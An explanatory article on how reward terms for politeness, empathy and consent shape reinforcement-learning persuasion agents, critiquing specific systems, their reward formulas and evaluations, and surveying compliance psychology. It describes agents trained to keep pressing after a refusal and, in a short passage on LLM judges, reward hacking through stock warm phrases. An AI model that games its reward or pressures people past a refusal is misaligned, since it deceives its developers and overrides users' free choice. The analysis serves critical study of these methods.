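# Politeness, empathy and consent terms in the rewards of persuasive dialogue agents

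## Persuasive dialogue agents and the rewards that train them

A persuasive dialogue agent is a program that talks with a person to change what they believe or do. Researchers have built such agents to raise money for charity, change eating habits and sell products. The agent is called the persuader, and the person it addresses, who may be real or simulated, is called the persuadee. The persuasion outcome is what the persuadee finally does or says, such as donating, agreeing, putting off the decision or refusing.

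Developers train many of these agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a high numerical score, called a reward. The choice of reward therefore strongly affects how the agent persuades. If the reward counts only donations, training encourages the agent to be courteous or to stop at a "no" only when doing so happens to bring in money. Some developers have added soft terms to the reward, which score something other than the persuasion outcome, such as politeness, empathy or respect for a refusal.

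### The donation task

Much of this research uses one dataset, PersuasionForGood, which holds 1,017 conversations among 1,285 participants. To collect it, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and assigned the roles at random. One of each pair tried to persuade the other to give part of their task earnings to the charity Save the Children. Persuaders received tips on strategy with example sentences, while persuadees knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Afterwards both typed the amount they wanted to give into a private text box. Of the persuadees, 545 (54%) gave something, and the average donation was $0.35. The private box matters because some people promised money in the chat and then gave less or nothing.

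Four research assistants labelled each sentence in 300 of the conversations, distinguishing ten persuasion strategies. Seven are appeals, which use logic, emotion, the charity's credibility, a personal story, the persuader's own intention to give ("self-modeling"), a small request followed by a larger one ("foot-in-the-door"), or practical information about how to donate. The other three are questions about whether the persuadee knows the charity, what they think of it and whether they have given before. Persuadees' sentences have their own labels, including "disagree donation" for a refusal. Only practical donation information had a statistically significant association with giving, and Wang and colleagues pointed out that the intention to give may have prompted the information, since people who already mean to give ask how to do it.

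The task instructions encouraged participants to continue until they reached an agreement, and each participant had to complete at least ten turns. A persuader who heard "no" on the third turn still had seven turns to fill. The dataset is therefore a rather poor source for learning when to stop persuading someone, because an agent that imitates its persuaders imitates people who had to keep talking even after an early refusal.

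### How a reward changes an agent

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, given the conversation so far. Reinforcement learning calls this set of probabilities the policy. Training repeats a short loop:

1. The agent reads the conversation so far and writes a reply.
2. A scoring procedure returns a reward, either for that reply or for the whole conversation once it has ended.
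3. An update to the model makes replies that scored better than expected more probable in similar conversations, and the others less probable.

The developers' intentions enter this loop only through the score. Where they care about several things at once, they commonly use a weighted sum, multiplying each term by a fixed number and adding the results:

R = w₁ · r(persuasion) + w₂ · r(politeness) + …

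Since the terms add up, an agent can lose points on one and win them back on another.

Two algorithms for the update step recur in this literature. One is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO computes the ratio of a reply's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. In practice it also uses a second learned model, the critic, to estimate the expected reward. The update compares the actual reward with this estimate, so that a reply doesn't get credit just because the conversation was easy.

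Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO from Shao and colleagues' *DeepSeekMath* (2024), has no critic. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With either algorithm, developers of language models usually add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this penalty to PPO's limit on step size.

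### What a "persuasion reward" may score

The term "persuasion reward" covers measurements that have little in common. The easiest to compute is similarity to a human persuader, which requires no persuadee during training. The reward scores how closely the agent's reply matches the wording or strategy of a gold response. The gold response is the reply the human persuader gave at the same point in a recorded dialogue. But a reply can resemble a human persuader's without being persuasive. In PersuasionForGood, 472 of the 1,017 persuadees donated nothing, so many gold responses come from conversations that failed.

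A second kind of reward scores the decision of a simulated persuadee. In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays the persuadee, with a hidden psychological profile that specifies how it should resist. The persuadee announces its decisions with fixed markers, which a program converts to scores: +3 for full acceptance, +1 for acceptance with a condition still to check, −1 for no decision and −3 for rejection. The agent can recover from a rejection, but the third one ends the conversation.

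Liu and colleagues trained the agent with GRPO on groups of four conversations per scenario. If one conversation ends in acceptance, two without a decision and one in rejection, their decision scores are 3, −1, −1 and −3, which average −0.5. The accepted conversation scores 3.5 points above that average, so training makes its replies more probable. If all four end the same way and earn equal scores, the agent learns nothing from comparing them. The researchers therefore added a reward for each turn. They asked the simulated persuadee three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it felt more open to the proposal than before, and rewarded any rise in the probability of "yes". With this reward, the agent won full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version without it.

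Those gains are large, but no humans took part in the evaluation, and the same trained agent's acceptance rate ranged from 45% to 75% depending on which language model played the persuadee. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) similarly uses PPO and GRPO to train a small Llama model to persuade a larger one.

Finally, a reward may score what a real person does, such as the sum they type into the private box. This comes closest to what a charity wants, but it is slow and expensive. Each conversation takes a person's time and yields a single number, and Liu and colleagues used 64 conversations for each training step.

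In *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda (2026) trained small predictors of agreement, donation and change of mind on real behaviour in the PersuasionForGood data. They then used the predictions as the reward while a language model played the persuadee. The donation predictor explained about 16% of the variation between people, and the agreement predictor explained about 1%, which was not statistically significant. A high predicted reward is therefore weak evidence that anyone would have donated.

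An invented conversation shows how much these rewards can differ. An agent asks a woman to donate $1 of her $2 earnings. She says she would rather not because money is tight this month. The agent could ask for 50 cents instead, adding that even this would help to feed a child, or it could tell her that this is fine and thank her for listening. Suppose the human persuader in the recorded dialogue stopped asking at this point, but a simulated persuadee gives in to the smaller request. Suppose also that the real woman types "ok, 50 cents" and then enters a donation of zero in the private box.

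| What the reward scores | Agent asks for 50 cents | Agent thanks her and stops |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gold response | low | high |
| Simulated decision, on the scale of Liu and colleagues | +3 | −3 |
| Money the woman gave | $0 | $0 |

Training on the first row would make the agent more likely to stop, and training on the second would make it more likely to press. The third row gives no reason to prefer either reply. The simulated decision registers the refusal only as a loss, which the agent can recover by changing the woman's mind. To make her earlier refusal matter, a developer has to add either a refusal term, which is a soft term that depends on what the agent does after a "no", or a rule outside the reward that ends the request.

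### Politeness, empathy, refusal and consent

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed the best-known account of politeness from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face, the public self-image that a person hopes others will uphold. They distinguish positive face, the wish for approval, from negative face, the wish to act without interference. A request for money threatens the persuadee's negative face because it puts pressure on a free choice. Refusing may also damage the persuadee's positive face, since few people like to look stingy.

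In this theory, politeness means softening such threats. Positive politeness addresses the listener's wish for approval, as in "You clearly care about children, and so do I." Negative politeness makes the imposition smaller, as in "If it isn't too much trouble, would you consider a small gift?" A speaker may also ask bluntly or only hint. Brown and Levinson claimed that their model held across cultures, but other scholars have disputed this. Their theory also includes the option of not making the request at all. This seems to be the right option after a refusal, but it leaves no request whose wording could be scored for politeness.

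Empathy has two senses here. In the first, the persuader tries to make the persuadee feel for the children, which Wang and colleagues list among the emotion appeals. In the second, used in soft terms, the agent's reply acknowledges the persuadee's feelings or circumstances ("I understand that money is tight"). The polite and empathetic persuaders of 2022 are rewarded for the second kind, which does not require the agent to feel anything.

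One of Liu and colleagues' per-turn questions covers empathy from the persuadee's perspective. They asked the simulated persuadee whether the persuader had shown genuine understanding of its worries. With an untrained agent, the answers moved towards "yes" over the conversation, while the answers about openness to the proposal stayed negative, so at least in the simulation, a persuadee can report being understood without being open to the proposal.

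A refusal is an utterance in which the persuadee declines the request. Hesitation and questions are harder to classify. In a sample dialogue from *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024), a user answers a request with "Maybe" and wants to know that the money won't go to waste. Hong and colleagues report that their agent's strength with sceptical users is that it tries to find and address the reason for their doubt. This is reasonable when a user is doubtful, but it would be more questionable after a refusal.

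Consent is agreement that is free, informed, specific to the request and open to withdrawal. The woman who typed "ok, 50 cents" may not have agreed freely, and she withdrew her agreement when she entered zero. The reward used by Zeng and colleagues includes a penalty for such changes of mind. The penalty could discourage an agent from pressuring people into promises they do not mean, but it could equally teach the agent to make withdrawal harder, and the reward is the same in both cases.

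### "Refine and Imitate"

An early reinforcement-learning persuader on the PersuasionForGood data had no soft term at all. Shi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Refine and Imitate*, wanted to cure two faults of the language models of the day, which repeated themselves and contradicted what either speaker had said. They considered a simulated persuadee as hard to build as the persuader itself, and so they did without one. At each turn of a recorded dialogue their model wrote ten candidate replies, and PPO updated it on these rewards:

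| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| The human persuader's own reply | 10 |
| Acceptable candidate that uses a persuasion strategy | 3 |
| Acceptable candidate without a strategy | 2 |
| Repetitive or inconsistent candidate | −2 |

Sentences of more than 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) lost a further 3 points. After the model's candidates were scored, the dialogue continued with the human's reply, so no persuadee answered the candidates during training and the reward did not depend on the persuasion outcome.

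The system tracked refusals for a narrow purpose, which was to catch candidates that contradicted them. Once a persuadee had declined to donate, a candidate such as "Thanks for your donation" counted as inconsistent. The repetition check flagged a candidate as a possible repetition if it shared at least half of its vocabulary with an earlier sentence, and a candidate lost points if it repeated a question that the persuadee had already answered. A second request for a donation, worded differently, seems to pass both the consistency and repetition checks. If it included an emotional appeal, it would earn 3 points, one more than a plain acceptance of the refusal.

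Shi and colleagues then had each version of the system talk to 50 people and measured their donations. The full system raised $0.53 per person, and 61% of people donated. The unmodified starting model raised $0.33 per person, and 50% donated. The system without the reinforcement-learning stage did best, at $0.62 and 72%, and users also rated it less repetitive than the full system, whose training had penalised repetition. With only 50 people per version, and significance tests only against the starting model, the difference between these two versions may be due to chance. Still, the extra donations cannot be credited to reinforcement learning. Much of the gain seems to come from a separate component that chose among candidate replies by imitating one human expert's choices.

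Two sample conversations show how Shi and colleagues thought about refusal. In one, a user says twice that they cannot give because they have only just started working. The full system continues with information about the charity, an emotional appeal and a hint that even a small sum would help, and the user offers 50 cents. In the other, a user gives the same reason to the version without reinforcement learning, which says that is ok, mentions that the user can give up to $2, and then asks whether the user has children. This user gives nothing but rates the conversation five out of five for persuasiveness. The researchers presented this conversation as the weaker one because, after the refusal, the model "didn't try hard to persuade with different strategies".

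## How politeness and empathy are turned into reward scores

To reward an agent for politeness or empathy, a developer needs a program that gives each reply a numerical score. Two early systems that used such scores came from the Indian Institute of Technology Patna. *Empathetic Persuasion* (Samad, Mishra and colleagues, July 2022) added an emotion term to the reward of an agent that seeks donations. *PEPDS* (Mishra, Samad and colleagues, October 2022) also added a politeness term, along with a second model that rewrites the agent's replies to make them more empathetic.

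Both systems run on GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is tiny by today's standards. They use a version that other researchers had already trained on the PersuasionForGood conversations. Although the systems are dated, their formulas are short enough to work through by hand, and newer systems still use parts of the method.

### Labelling the human persuaders

Both systems sort each reply into a category and check whether the gold response belongs to the same category, without measuring how polite or empathetic the reply is. The researchers therefore had to label the human persuaders' messages before they could train anything.

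To score emotion, researchers started with EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of about 25,000 conversations about emotional situations, labeled with 32 emotions. They merged nine pairs of similar labels, such as "sad" and "devastated", which left 23. They then trained a classifier on these conversations, ran it on PersuasionForGood and had three annotators correct a sample of the results. In the version by Samad and colleagues, the sample covered 385 of the 1,017 conversations. They used the corrected labels to train a second classifier, which supplied the emotion scores during reinforcement learning.

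These labels describe the emotion in the persuader's own sentence, such as "caring", "sentimental" or "impressed", so they measure empathy rather indirectly. "I understand that money is tight" might be labelled "caring", but so might a sentence about hungry children that ignores what the persuadee just said.

For politeness, the annotators assigned about 5,300 of the persuaders' sentences to one of three strategies from Brown and Levinson's theory: positive politeness, negative politeness and "off-record" politeness (hinting). None of these labels covers a rude sentence or a blunt request, so the classifier has to put "Just give a dollar" into one of the three polite categories. The politeness term therefore cannot separate polite sentences from impolite ones, only one kind of politeness from another.

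The persuasion term uses the strategy labels that came with PersuasionForGood. The accuracy of the classifiers varied a good deal:

| Classifier | Number of labels | Accuracy, Samad and colleagues | Accuracy, Mishra and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion strategy | 11 | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| Emotion | 23 | 58.1% | 67.1% |
| Politeness strategy | 3 | not used | 90.1% |

The emotion classifier was wrong about a third of the time in one system and about two fifths of the time in the other.

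### The label-match score

A classifier of this kind assigns a probability to every label, and the probabilities add up to 1. Let p be the probability that it assigns to the gold response's label when it processes the agent's reply. Samad and colleagues start with p and subtract the combined probability of all the other labels, multiplied by a penalty factor β:

score = p − β(1 − p)

They set β to 2, which gives

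score = p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2.

The score runs from −2, when the classifier gives the gold label a probability p of 0, to +1, when p is 1. It is zero at p = 2/3, so a reply with p = 0.6 scores −0.2 even though the gold label is the most probable one. Setting β to 1 would lower the break-even point to 1/2, and setting it to 3 would raise it to 3/4.

With 23 emotions, some of them similar, a classifier may well split its probability among several reasonable labels and give none of them more than 2/3. The formula also treats all wrong labels alike, so if the gold label is "caring", a reply classified as "trusting" loses as much as one classified as "angry".

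The formula printed in *PEPDS* is different, and it cannot do what the researchers wanted. It takes the probability of the gold response's own label, which the agent's reply does not affect, and subtracts β times the sum of the reply's probabilities over all the labels, including the gold one. That sum is always 1 and β is 2, so the score is the gold response's probability minus 2, whatever the agent writes. An agent trained on this formula would learn nothing from the strategy, emotion and politeness terms.

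This is probably a misprint. Mishra and colleagues write that they reward replies whose label matches the gold label, and the formula for the earlier system, which had three of the same authors, does this. The paper alone doesn't show which version they used to train the agent.

### One reply through all five terms

One of the two further terms in the PEPDS reward is METEOR, a measure from machine translation that compares the words of the agent's reply with those of the gold response and counts synonyms as matches. It is less well suited to dialogue than to translation, because good translations of a sentence share its meaning and so should resemble each other, while good replies to a person who is short of money can say different things.

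The other term measures repetition by dividing the number of words that the agent's reply shares with its previous reply by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The researchers intended it to discourage repetition, but both papers print it with a plus sign and a positive weight, so as printed it slightly rewards the agent for repeating itself.

Suppose a persuadee writes, "I'd like to help, but money is tight this month." In the recorded dialogue, the human persuader answers, "I'm sorry to hear that, but even a few cents would help a child." This answer is labelled foot-in-the-door, caring and positive politeness. The agent replies, "That sounds hard. Any amount at all would make a difference to the children." Most people would probably call this reply caring too, but suppose the classifier gives "caring" a probability of only 0.30 and "sad" most of the rest. The table uses the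 3p − 2 score and the final PEPDS weights of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The measurements are invented.

| Term | Measurement | Score | Score if the classifier recognises "caring" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion strategy | p = 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Emotion | p = 0.30 | −1.10 | 0.70 (p = 0.90) |
| Politeness strategy | p = 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| METEOR | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Overlap with previous reply | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
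| **Weighted sum** | | **−0.035** | **0.505** |

The misclassification costs the reply 0.54 points, which is more than a perfect match on persuasion strategy could earn it (0.3).

The gold label can also be wrong. Mishra and colleagues had checked emotion labels for 4,000 of the roughly 10,600 sentences by human persuaders. The other gold labels presumably came from a classifier too, in which case the reward for those sentences compares two classifier predictions.

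### From the score to the update

Both systems follow the training procedure of Shi and colleagues but use two candidate replies per turn instead of ten. The gold response again receives a fixed 10 points.

In both systems the weights add up to 1 and no term can exceed 1, so the best possible candidate earns 1 point, compared with 10 for the gold response. Before the update, the researchers normalise the rewards, which usually means subtracting the average and dividing by the spread. If a turn has one perfect candidate and one with the lowest possible score, −1.6, the average including the gold response is (10 + 1 − 1.6) / 3, or about 3.1. Even the perfect candidate is well below that, and PPO makes below-average replies less probable.

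The researchers appear to have normalised gold responses and candidates together. If so, no candidate can score above average. Training would always encourage the human persuader's own sentence, and the emotion and politeness terms would decide only how strongly it discourages each candidate. This inference depends on a detail that both papers treat briefly, but it suggests that the agents learned mainly by imitation, with the emotion and politeness terms as a correction.

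### The persuadee's place in the reward

Because the label-match score compares the agent with a human persuader, the agent scores highest when it is exactly as polite as that person was, in the same way. In the earlier example, a woman would rather not donate because money is tight. If the agent tells her that this is fine and thanks her for listening, its score depends on what the recorded persuader did. If that person made an emotional appeal, and the classifier gives this strategy a probability of 0.05 in the agent's reply, the strategy term is −1.85, close to the minimum. If the recorded persuader had also thanked her and stopped, the same reply would score well. But many of the recorded persuaders kept going, as their instructions encouraged.

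None of the reward terms in either case takes the woman's message as an input, although the message is part of the text from which the model generates its reply. No user takes part in the training, so she never answers the agent, even though both teams justify reinforcement learning partly by its ability to learn from users' feedback.

The older system handled refusals slightly better, since Shi and colleagues penalised candidate responses that were inconsistent with a refusal. This penalty was the only part of their reward that depended on a refusal. Samad and colleagues added an emotion term but dropped the penalty. Their own "consistency" reward uses METEOR to compare the generated response with the gold response.

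One reason Mishra and colleagues give for adding politeness is that polite wording may emphasise people's freedom to be persuaded or not. Their reward can favour wording that mentions this freedom, provided that the recorded persuader used similar wording, but nothing in it would make the agent respect the person's choice.

### Results of the two 2022 systems

Samad and colleagues had 20 people talk to their agent and rate it. In the other study, three experts employed by the research group rated 40 dialogues. Both papers compare their agent with the GPT-2 model it started from and with Shi and colleagues' full system.

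| System | Persuasiveness (1–5) | Empathy (1–5) | Agreed to donate | Replies with a persuasion strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | not rated | 0.50 | 49.2% |
| Shi and colleagues | 2.98 | not rated | 0.61 | 51.2% |
| Samad and colleagues | 3.91 | 3.51 | 0.68 | 55.4% |
| Mishra and colleagues, before rewriting | 3.39 | 3.91 | 0.64 | 60.0% |
| Mishra and colleagues, after rewriting | 3.77 | 4.21 | 0.67 | 60.0% |

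The first two rows of the table cast doubt on the apparent benefit of the soft terms. Every figure in them is identical in both papers to the last decimal, as are the ratings for consistency, fluency and repetition, although the two studies had different evaluators. The donation rates of 0.50 and 0.61 also match those that Shi and colleagues had measured. The later papers probably reused at least some of these numbers. If so, the table compares results from strangers on Amazon Mechanical Turk with results from a different group of people, some of them colleagues of the developers.

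The donation rates are also imprecise. With 20 people, a rate of 0.68 has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way, which easily includes 0.61. Twenty people with one conversation each could not produce a rate of 0.68, since 13 donors would make 0.65 and 14 would make 0.70. Some of them must have talked to the agent more than once, or the researchers must have averaged in some other way. Both papers describe the figure as the share of users who agreed to donate, which the PersuasionForGood collection had shown to be a weaker outcome than money entered in a private box.

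The improvement over the older systems, if real, is hard to credit to politeness or empathy, because the new agents differ from the old ones in several terms and the human evaluation did not include a version trained with neither term. The agent without a politeness term did at least as well on persuasiveness and donations as the one with it, though different people rated the two.

It is unclear whether the soft terms changed the qualities they were meant to change. Neither team reports an empathy or politeness figure for the older systems. Mishra and colleagues do report that their agent's politeness strategy matched that of the gold response 41.1% of the time, and this match is what the politeness term rewards. Guessing at random among the three strategies would give 33%, and always using the most common one might give more.

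In one of their sample conversations, the user writes that they are not sure whether to donate. The agent replies, "Do you really care about children?" The user says that they do, the agent repeats that every little bit helps, and the user ends up giving 50 cents. The conversation received 3 out of 3 for politeness strategy, 4 out of 5 for empathy and 5 out of 5 for persuasiveness. The politeness rating measured whether the strategy was consistent over the dialogue, so a guilt-inducing question would not necessarily have lowered it.

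### Rewriting replies to add empathy

The last step in PEPDS happens after training and is not part of the reward. A classifier labels each reply "empathetic" or "non-empathetic", and a second language model, BART, rewrites the non-empathetic ones.

BART needed examples of the same sentence with and without empathy, which no dataset provided. Mishra and colleagues produced them backwards:

1. The annotators divided the 23 emotion labels into empathetic and non-empathetic ones. By this standard, about 80% of the persuaders' 4,000 checked sentences were already empathetic.
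2. The researchers multiplied these sentences by translating them into Chinese and back, which gave 9,543.
3. A paraphrasing model reworded all of them. In 3,287 cases the result no longer counted as empathetic.
4. After another round of translation to enlarge the set, BART learned to turn the flat paraphrases back into the originals.

Rewriting raised the share of empathetic replies from 67.3% to 78.1%, close to the figure for the human persuaders. The developers used an empathy classifier both to choose which replies to rewrite and to measure the result. They describe training only one for the final system, so both steps probably used the same classifier, and the result mainly shows that BART can change that classifier's output. About 33% of replies had counted as non-empathetic, and the gain of 11 points corresponds to only a third of those, which is less than one might expect. However,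 the average empathy score from the raters also rose, from 3.91 to 4.21.

The share of replies with a persuasion strategy (59.98%) and the politeness figure (41.117%) are both the same before and after BART rewrote the replies. The politeness figure would be very unlikely to match to three decimal places if the researchers had measured the rewritten replies separately. They say that the perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) listed for the complete system comes from the version without rewriting, and the other two figures may too. The unchanged persuasion figure could also mean that BART adjusts the tone without changing the persuasion.

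The sample conversations suggest that rewriting could affect more than tone. When a user says that they still have to think about it, BART adds empathy as intended, by putting "That is understandable" before the agent's next question and leaving the question unchanged. But when the user in the same conversation asks to hear more about the charity, BART adds a request to donate some or all of their payment before the agent's plain description of Save the Children. It may have added this request because it learned from the sentences of people who were asking for donations.

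### Politeness measured against the other speaker

A reward can also depend on how the user talks. In *GenPADS*, Mishra, Firdaus and Ekbal (2023) built a politeness classifier for task-oriented dialogue, such as making a booking, and applied it to the user's utterances as well as the agent's.

*GENTEEL-NEGOTIATOR* (Priya, Chigrupaatii and colleagues, 2025) goes further by making the user's politeness part of the reward. Its agent, which runs on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, sells travel packages and electronic goods and negotiates prices and extras with customers. The reward is a weighted sum of seven terms, two of which concern politeness. Both use a 2013 classifier that scores the politeness of requests with nearly 70% accuracy.

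The first politeness term is the politeness of the agent's reply minus that of the customer's message. It is meant to ensure that the agent is at least as polite as the customer. A factor of cos(π/2 · m/M), where m is the current turn and M is the maximum number of turns, shrinks the term as the conversation goes on, so that the agent can begin formally and become friendlier. In a ten-turn conversation, the factor is 0.99 at the first turn, 0.71 at the fifth and 0 at the last.

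The customer's politeness score shifts the rewards for all possible replies by the same amount, so this formula does not reward the agent for answering a rude customer differently from a courteous one. For example, if two possible replies have politeness scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the customer's message scores 0.6, the replies earn 0.3 and 0.1 before the factor is applied. If the customer was rude and scores 0.2, they earn 0.7 and 0.5. The more polite reply earns 0.2 more in both cases.

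The second term compares the agent's reply with the customer's next message and is highest when the two are equally polite. Of all the rewards in these systems, this one comes closest to depending on how the other person responds. But training includes no live or simulated customer, so the next message has to come from the dataset, where the customer was answering someone else's reply. (In the travel data, Google's Gemini model wrote both sides of the conversation.) The term also measures only politeness, so "No, thank you, that's very kind" and "Yes, thank you, that's very kind" should get much the same score.

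Priya and colleagues want the two speakers to become more alike in politeness towards the end of a conversation. But they multiply the term that rewards this by the same shrinking factor, so the incentive weakens as the conversation goes on and disappears on the last turn.

In the researchers' evaluation on the travel conversations, human raters gave the agent 4.17 out of 5 for closeness to the customer and 4.78 for the fairness of the outcome. A Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned without this reward scored 3.54 and 3.01. The agent also had higher automatic politeness scores, but these have the same names and structure as the two politeness rewards it was trained to raise, so higher scores are to be expected.

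One of their examples of a poor reply shows what counts as quality here. A customer asks, "Can you please go down to $1250?", and a competing system based on GPT-3.5 answers, "Yes, we can!" Priya and colleagues object that the reply has no polite tone and does not negotiate any further, even though it gives the customer the price they asked for.

### Language models as judges

Newer systems can score replies without emotion labels or gold responses by using a language model as a judge. The developer writes instructions that describe good behaviour, and the judge receives them with the conversation and returns a score.

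*Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) presents a dialogue agent for price negotiations at online travel agencies. Its method, Reward-Enhanced Policy Optimization (REPO), combines three sources of reward. One is a reward model trained on human preferences, meant to produce a persuasive style and human-like conversation. Another is a judge that evaluates the agent's broader behaviour, including whether it follows the company's standard operating procedure and provides "emotional value".

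A judge avoids several weaknesses of the 2022 rewards. It can give a high score to a kind reply that no human persuader happened to write, and it does not have to choose among 23 emotions. It can also take the persuadee's last message into account. If the persuadee has just said that money is tight, a judge could in principle mark down a reply that ignores this. The label-match score cannot do so.

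Whether the judge will mark down a second request depends on its instructions. An agent might respond to a woman's refusal with "I'm so sorry, that sounds really stressful. You obviously have a kind heart, and even 50 cents would mean a lot." A judge instructed to look for emotional value might well score this above "That's fine, thanks for your time." If the operating procedure also calls for a smaller request after a refusal, the agent would lose points on both criteria for accepting her answer. The judge would then be treating her refusal only as a reason for the agent to express sympathy and make a new offer.

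It also matters whose view of the conversation the score represents. Liu and colleagues asked the simulated persuadee whether the persuader had understood its worries. The REPO judge assesses the agent from outside the conversation, so a reply can earn points for emotional value even if the person who receives it finds it insincere.

An agent trained against a judge may also learn phrases that reliably earn high scores, whatever the situation. This is reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its developers did not intend. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* combines several reward sources partly because a single source is vulnerable to such hacking. Combining sources protects against hacking only where the sources have different errors. A preference model that favours a persuasive, human-like style and a judge that scores emotional value could easily both overrate the same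 warm phrases.

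## Whether courtesy, empathy and a stated right to refuse make people comply more

Adding a reward term for courtesy, empathy or consent matters only if the persuasion reward would not produce the same behaviour by itself. If courteous requests raise more money than blunt ones, an agent could learn to be courteous from the persuasion reward alone. If they raise less, the two terms conflict, and their weights determine which prevails. Psychologists were testing whether soft wording increases compliance long before anyone trained a dialogue agent. Most of their results suggest that it does, although the effects are considerably smaller in the more careful studies.

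### Why pressure can backfire

People who feel pushed often resist, even when they might otherwise have agreed. The psychologist Jack Brehm named this reactance in 1966. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) describes how it develops. A person believes they are free to do something, and a message seems to threaten that freedom. The more they value the freedom, the more motivated they are to get it back. They may then do the opposite of what the message recommends, or restore their freedom less directly, for example by thinking worse of whoever sent it.

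In the donation task, a persuadee is free to keep the whole $2. "You could consider a small gift" threatens that freedom less than "You have to help these children." According to reactance theory, people resist threats to their freedom, so a persuader has a practical reason to be polite.

For decades, researchers inferred reactance from its supposed effects, so they could attribute almost any failed appeal to it. In 2005 Dillard and Shen proposed a direct measure, which combines people's ratings of their anger with a count of their negative thoughts while reading the message. A separate scale measures whether people feel a message threatens their freedom. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* lists the scale's four statements, including "The message tried to manipulate me" and "The message tried to pressure me".

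*Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) describes a meta-analysis by Ma, Ebesu and Dillard, which combined the results of 35 studies of written health messages with 10,658 participants in total. Phrases such as "must" and "have to" made people feel their freedom was threatened, and people who felt this reported more anger and negative thoughts, a response called reactance. People with stronger reactance were less persuaded, but this link was relatively weak. The researchers left out studies of prosocial behaviour, such as organ donation, so their results may not apply to charity.

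They also found that the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. A politeness score with a soft penalty for words like "must" could therefore remove those words without reducing the pressure much.

*Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance* examined campaigns for a law that treats everyone as an organ donor unless they object. People who planned to object, or had not decided, felt more threatened and angrier than those who planned to donate. If the same is true of charity requests, pressure most upsets the people who already want to refuse. An agent whose reward counts only donations would lose little reward by annoying them, since most would probably not have given anyway.

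Health campaigners sometimes try to undo reactance with a restoration postscript, a short ending that reminds readers the choice is theirs. The postscript leaves the forceful message in place and is meant to keep readers from rejecting it. *Psychological Reactance and Promotional Health Messages* (Miller, Lane and colleagues, 2007) studied the restoration of freedom together with controlling language, and *Reducing Psychological Reactance to Health Promotion Messages* (Richards, Bessarabova and colleagues, 2022) compared postscripts with reminders that come before the appeal.

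### "But you are free to refuse"

In the best-known experiment on telling people they may refuse, Guéguen and Pascual (2000), *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, four young assistants asked 80 passers-by in a shopping mall for coins to take the bus. Half of the people heard only this request, while the rest were also told, "But you are free to accept or to refuse."

In the first group, 4 of 40 people agreed (10%), compared with 19 of 40 in the second (47.5%). Those who agreed gave an average of 3.25 francs in the first group and 7.05 in the second. The extra sentence raised the average amount collected per person approached roughly tenfold, from about 0.33 francs to about 3.35.

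Both versions included "Sorry Madam/Sir" and "please", so the experiment tested the effect of mentioning freedom, not the effect of courtesy. No third group heard a different extra sentence, so the experiment cannot rule out that saying more would have helped whatever the content. The average gift in the first group is based on only four people.

Guéguen and Pascual offered four possible explanations without testing them against each other:

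- People who feel free may commit themselves more readily.
- The sentence may remind them of a social duty to help.
- It may lead them to see the decision as their own instead of a response to outside pressure.
- It may make them feel guilty about refusing.

If guilt is the reason, a sentence that permits refusal works by making refusal harder.

The technique became known as "but you are free", and later researchers tried it on many other requests. In *Free to Say No* (2019), similar wording made people on a university campus more willing to complete a survey or lend a stranger their phone. According to PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know*, a 2013 meta-analysis by Christopher Carpenter covered 42 studies with over 22,000 people and found that the technique doubled the chance of success. The increase in the original experiment was larger, at nearly fivefold.

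A later meta-analysis, *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* (Fillon, Souchet and colleagues, 2023), is much less encouraging. It covered 52 experiments with 19,528 people, and the researchers included Pascual, who helped to invent the technique. Across all the experiments, the effect was 0.44 standard deviations, which psychologists would call small to medium. But the researchers judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. This is compatible with a moderate benefit, no benefit or even a slight disadvantage.

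Fillon and colleagues also estimated that studies like these should produce a statistically significant result only about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if the technique had no effect. The large number of published successes is therefore hard to explain unless researchers tended not to publish failures, or analysed their data in ways that favoured a positive result.

The effect was also stronger face to face than in other settings. On this evidence, typing "you are free to refuse" in a text chat may raise donations only slightly, if at all.

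### Asking for less after a refusal

Another technique, "door-in-the-face", is to make a large request, wait for the refusal and then make a smaller one. Cialdini, Vincent and colleagues (1975), in *Reciprocal concessions procedure for inducing compliance*, tried it on students at Arizona State University. In one experiment, they asked 72 students to volunteer to take young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. They had first asked some of these students to volunteer regularly at a juvenile detention centre for two years. Students who had turned this down agreed to the zoo trip much more often than students who heard only the smaller request.

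Cialdini and colleagues explained this by the social norm of returning favours. The smaller request looks like a concession, so people feel they should make one too. The result has held up better than many from that period. Oliver Genschow's team repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern, as he describes in *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

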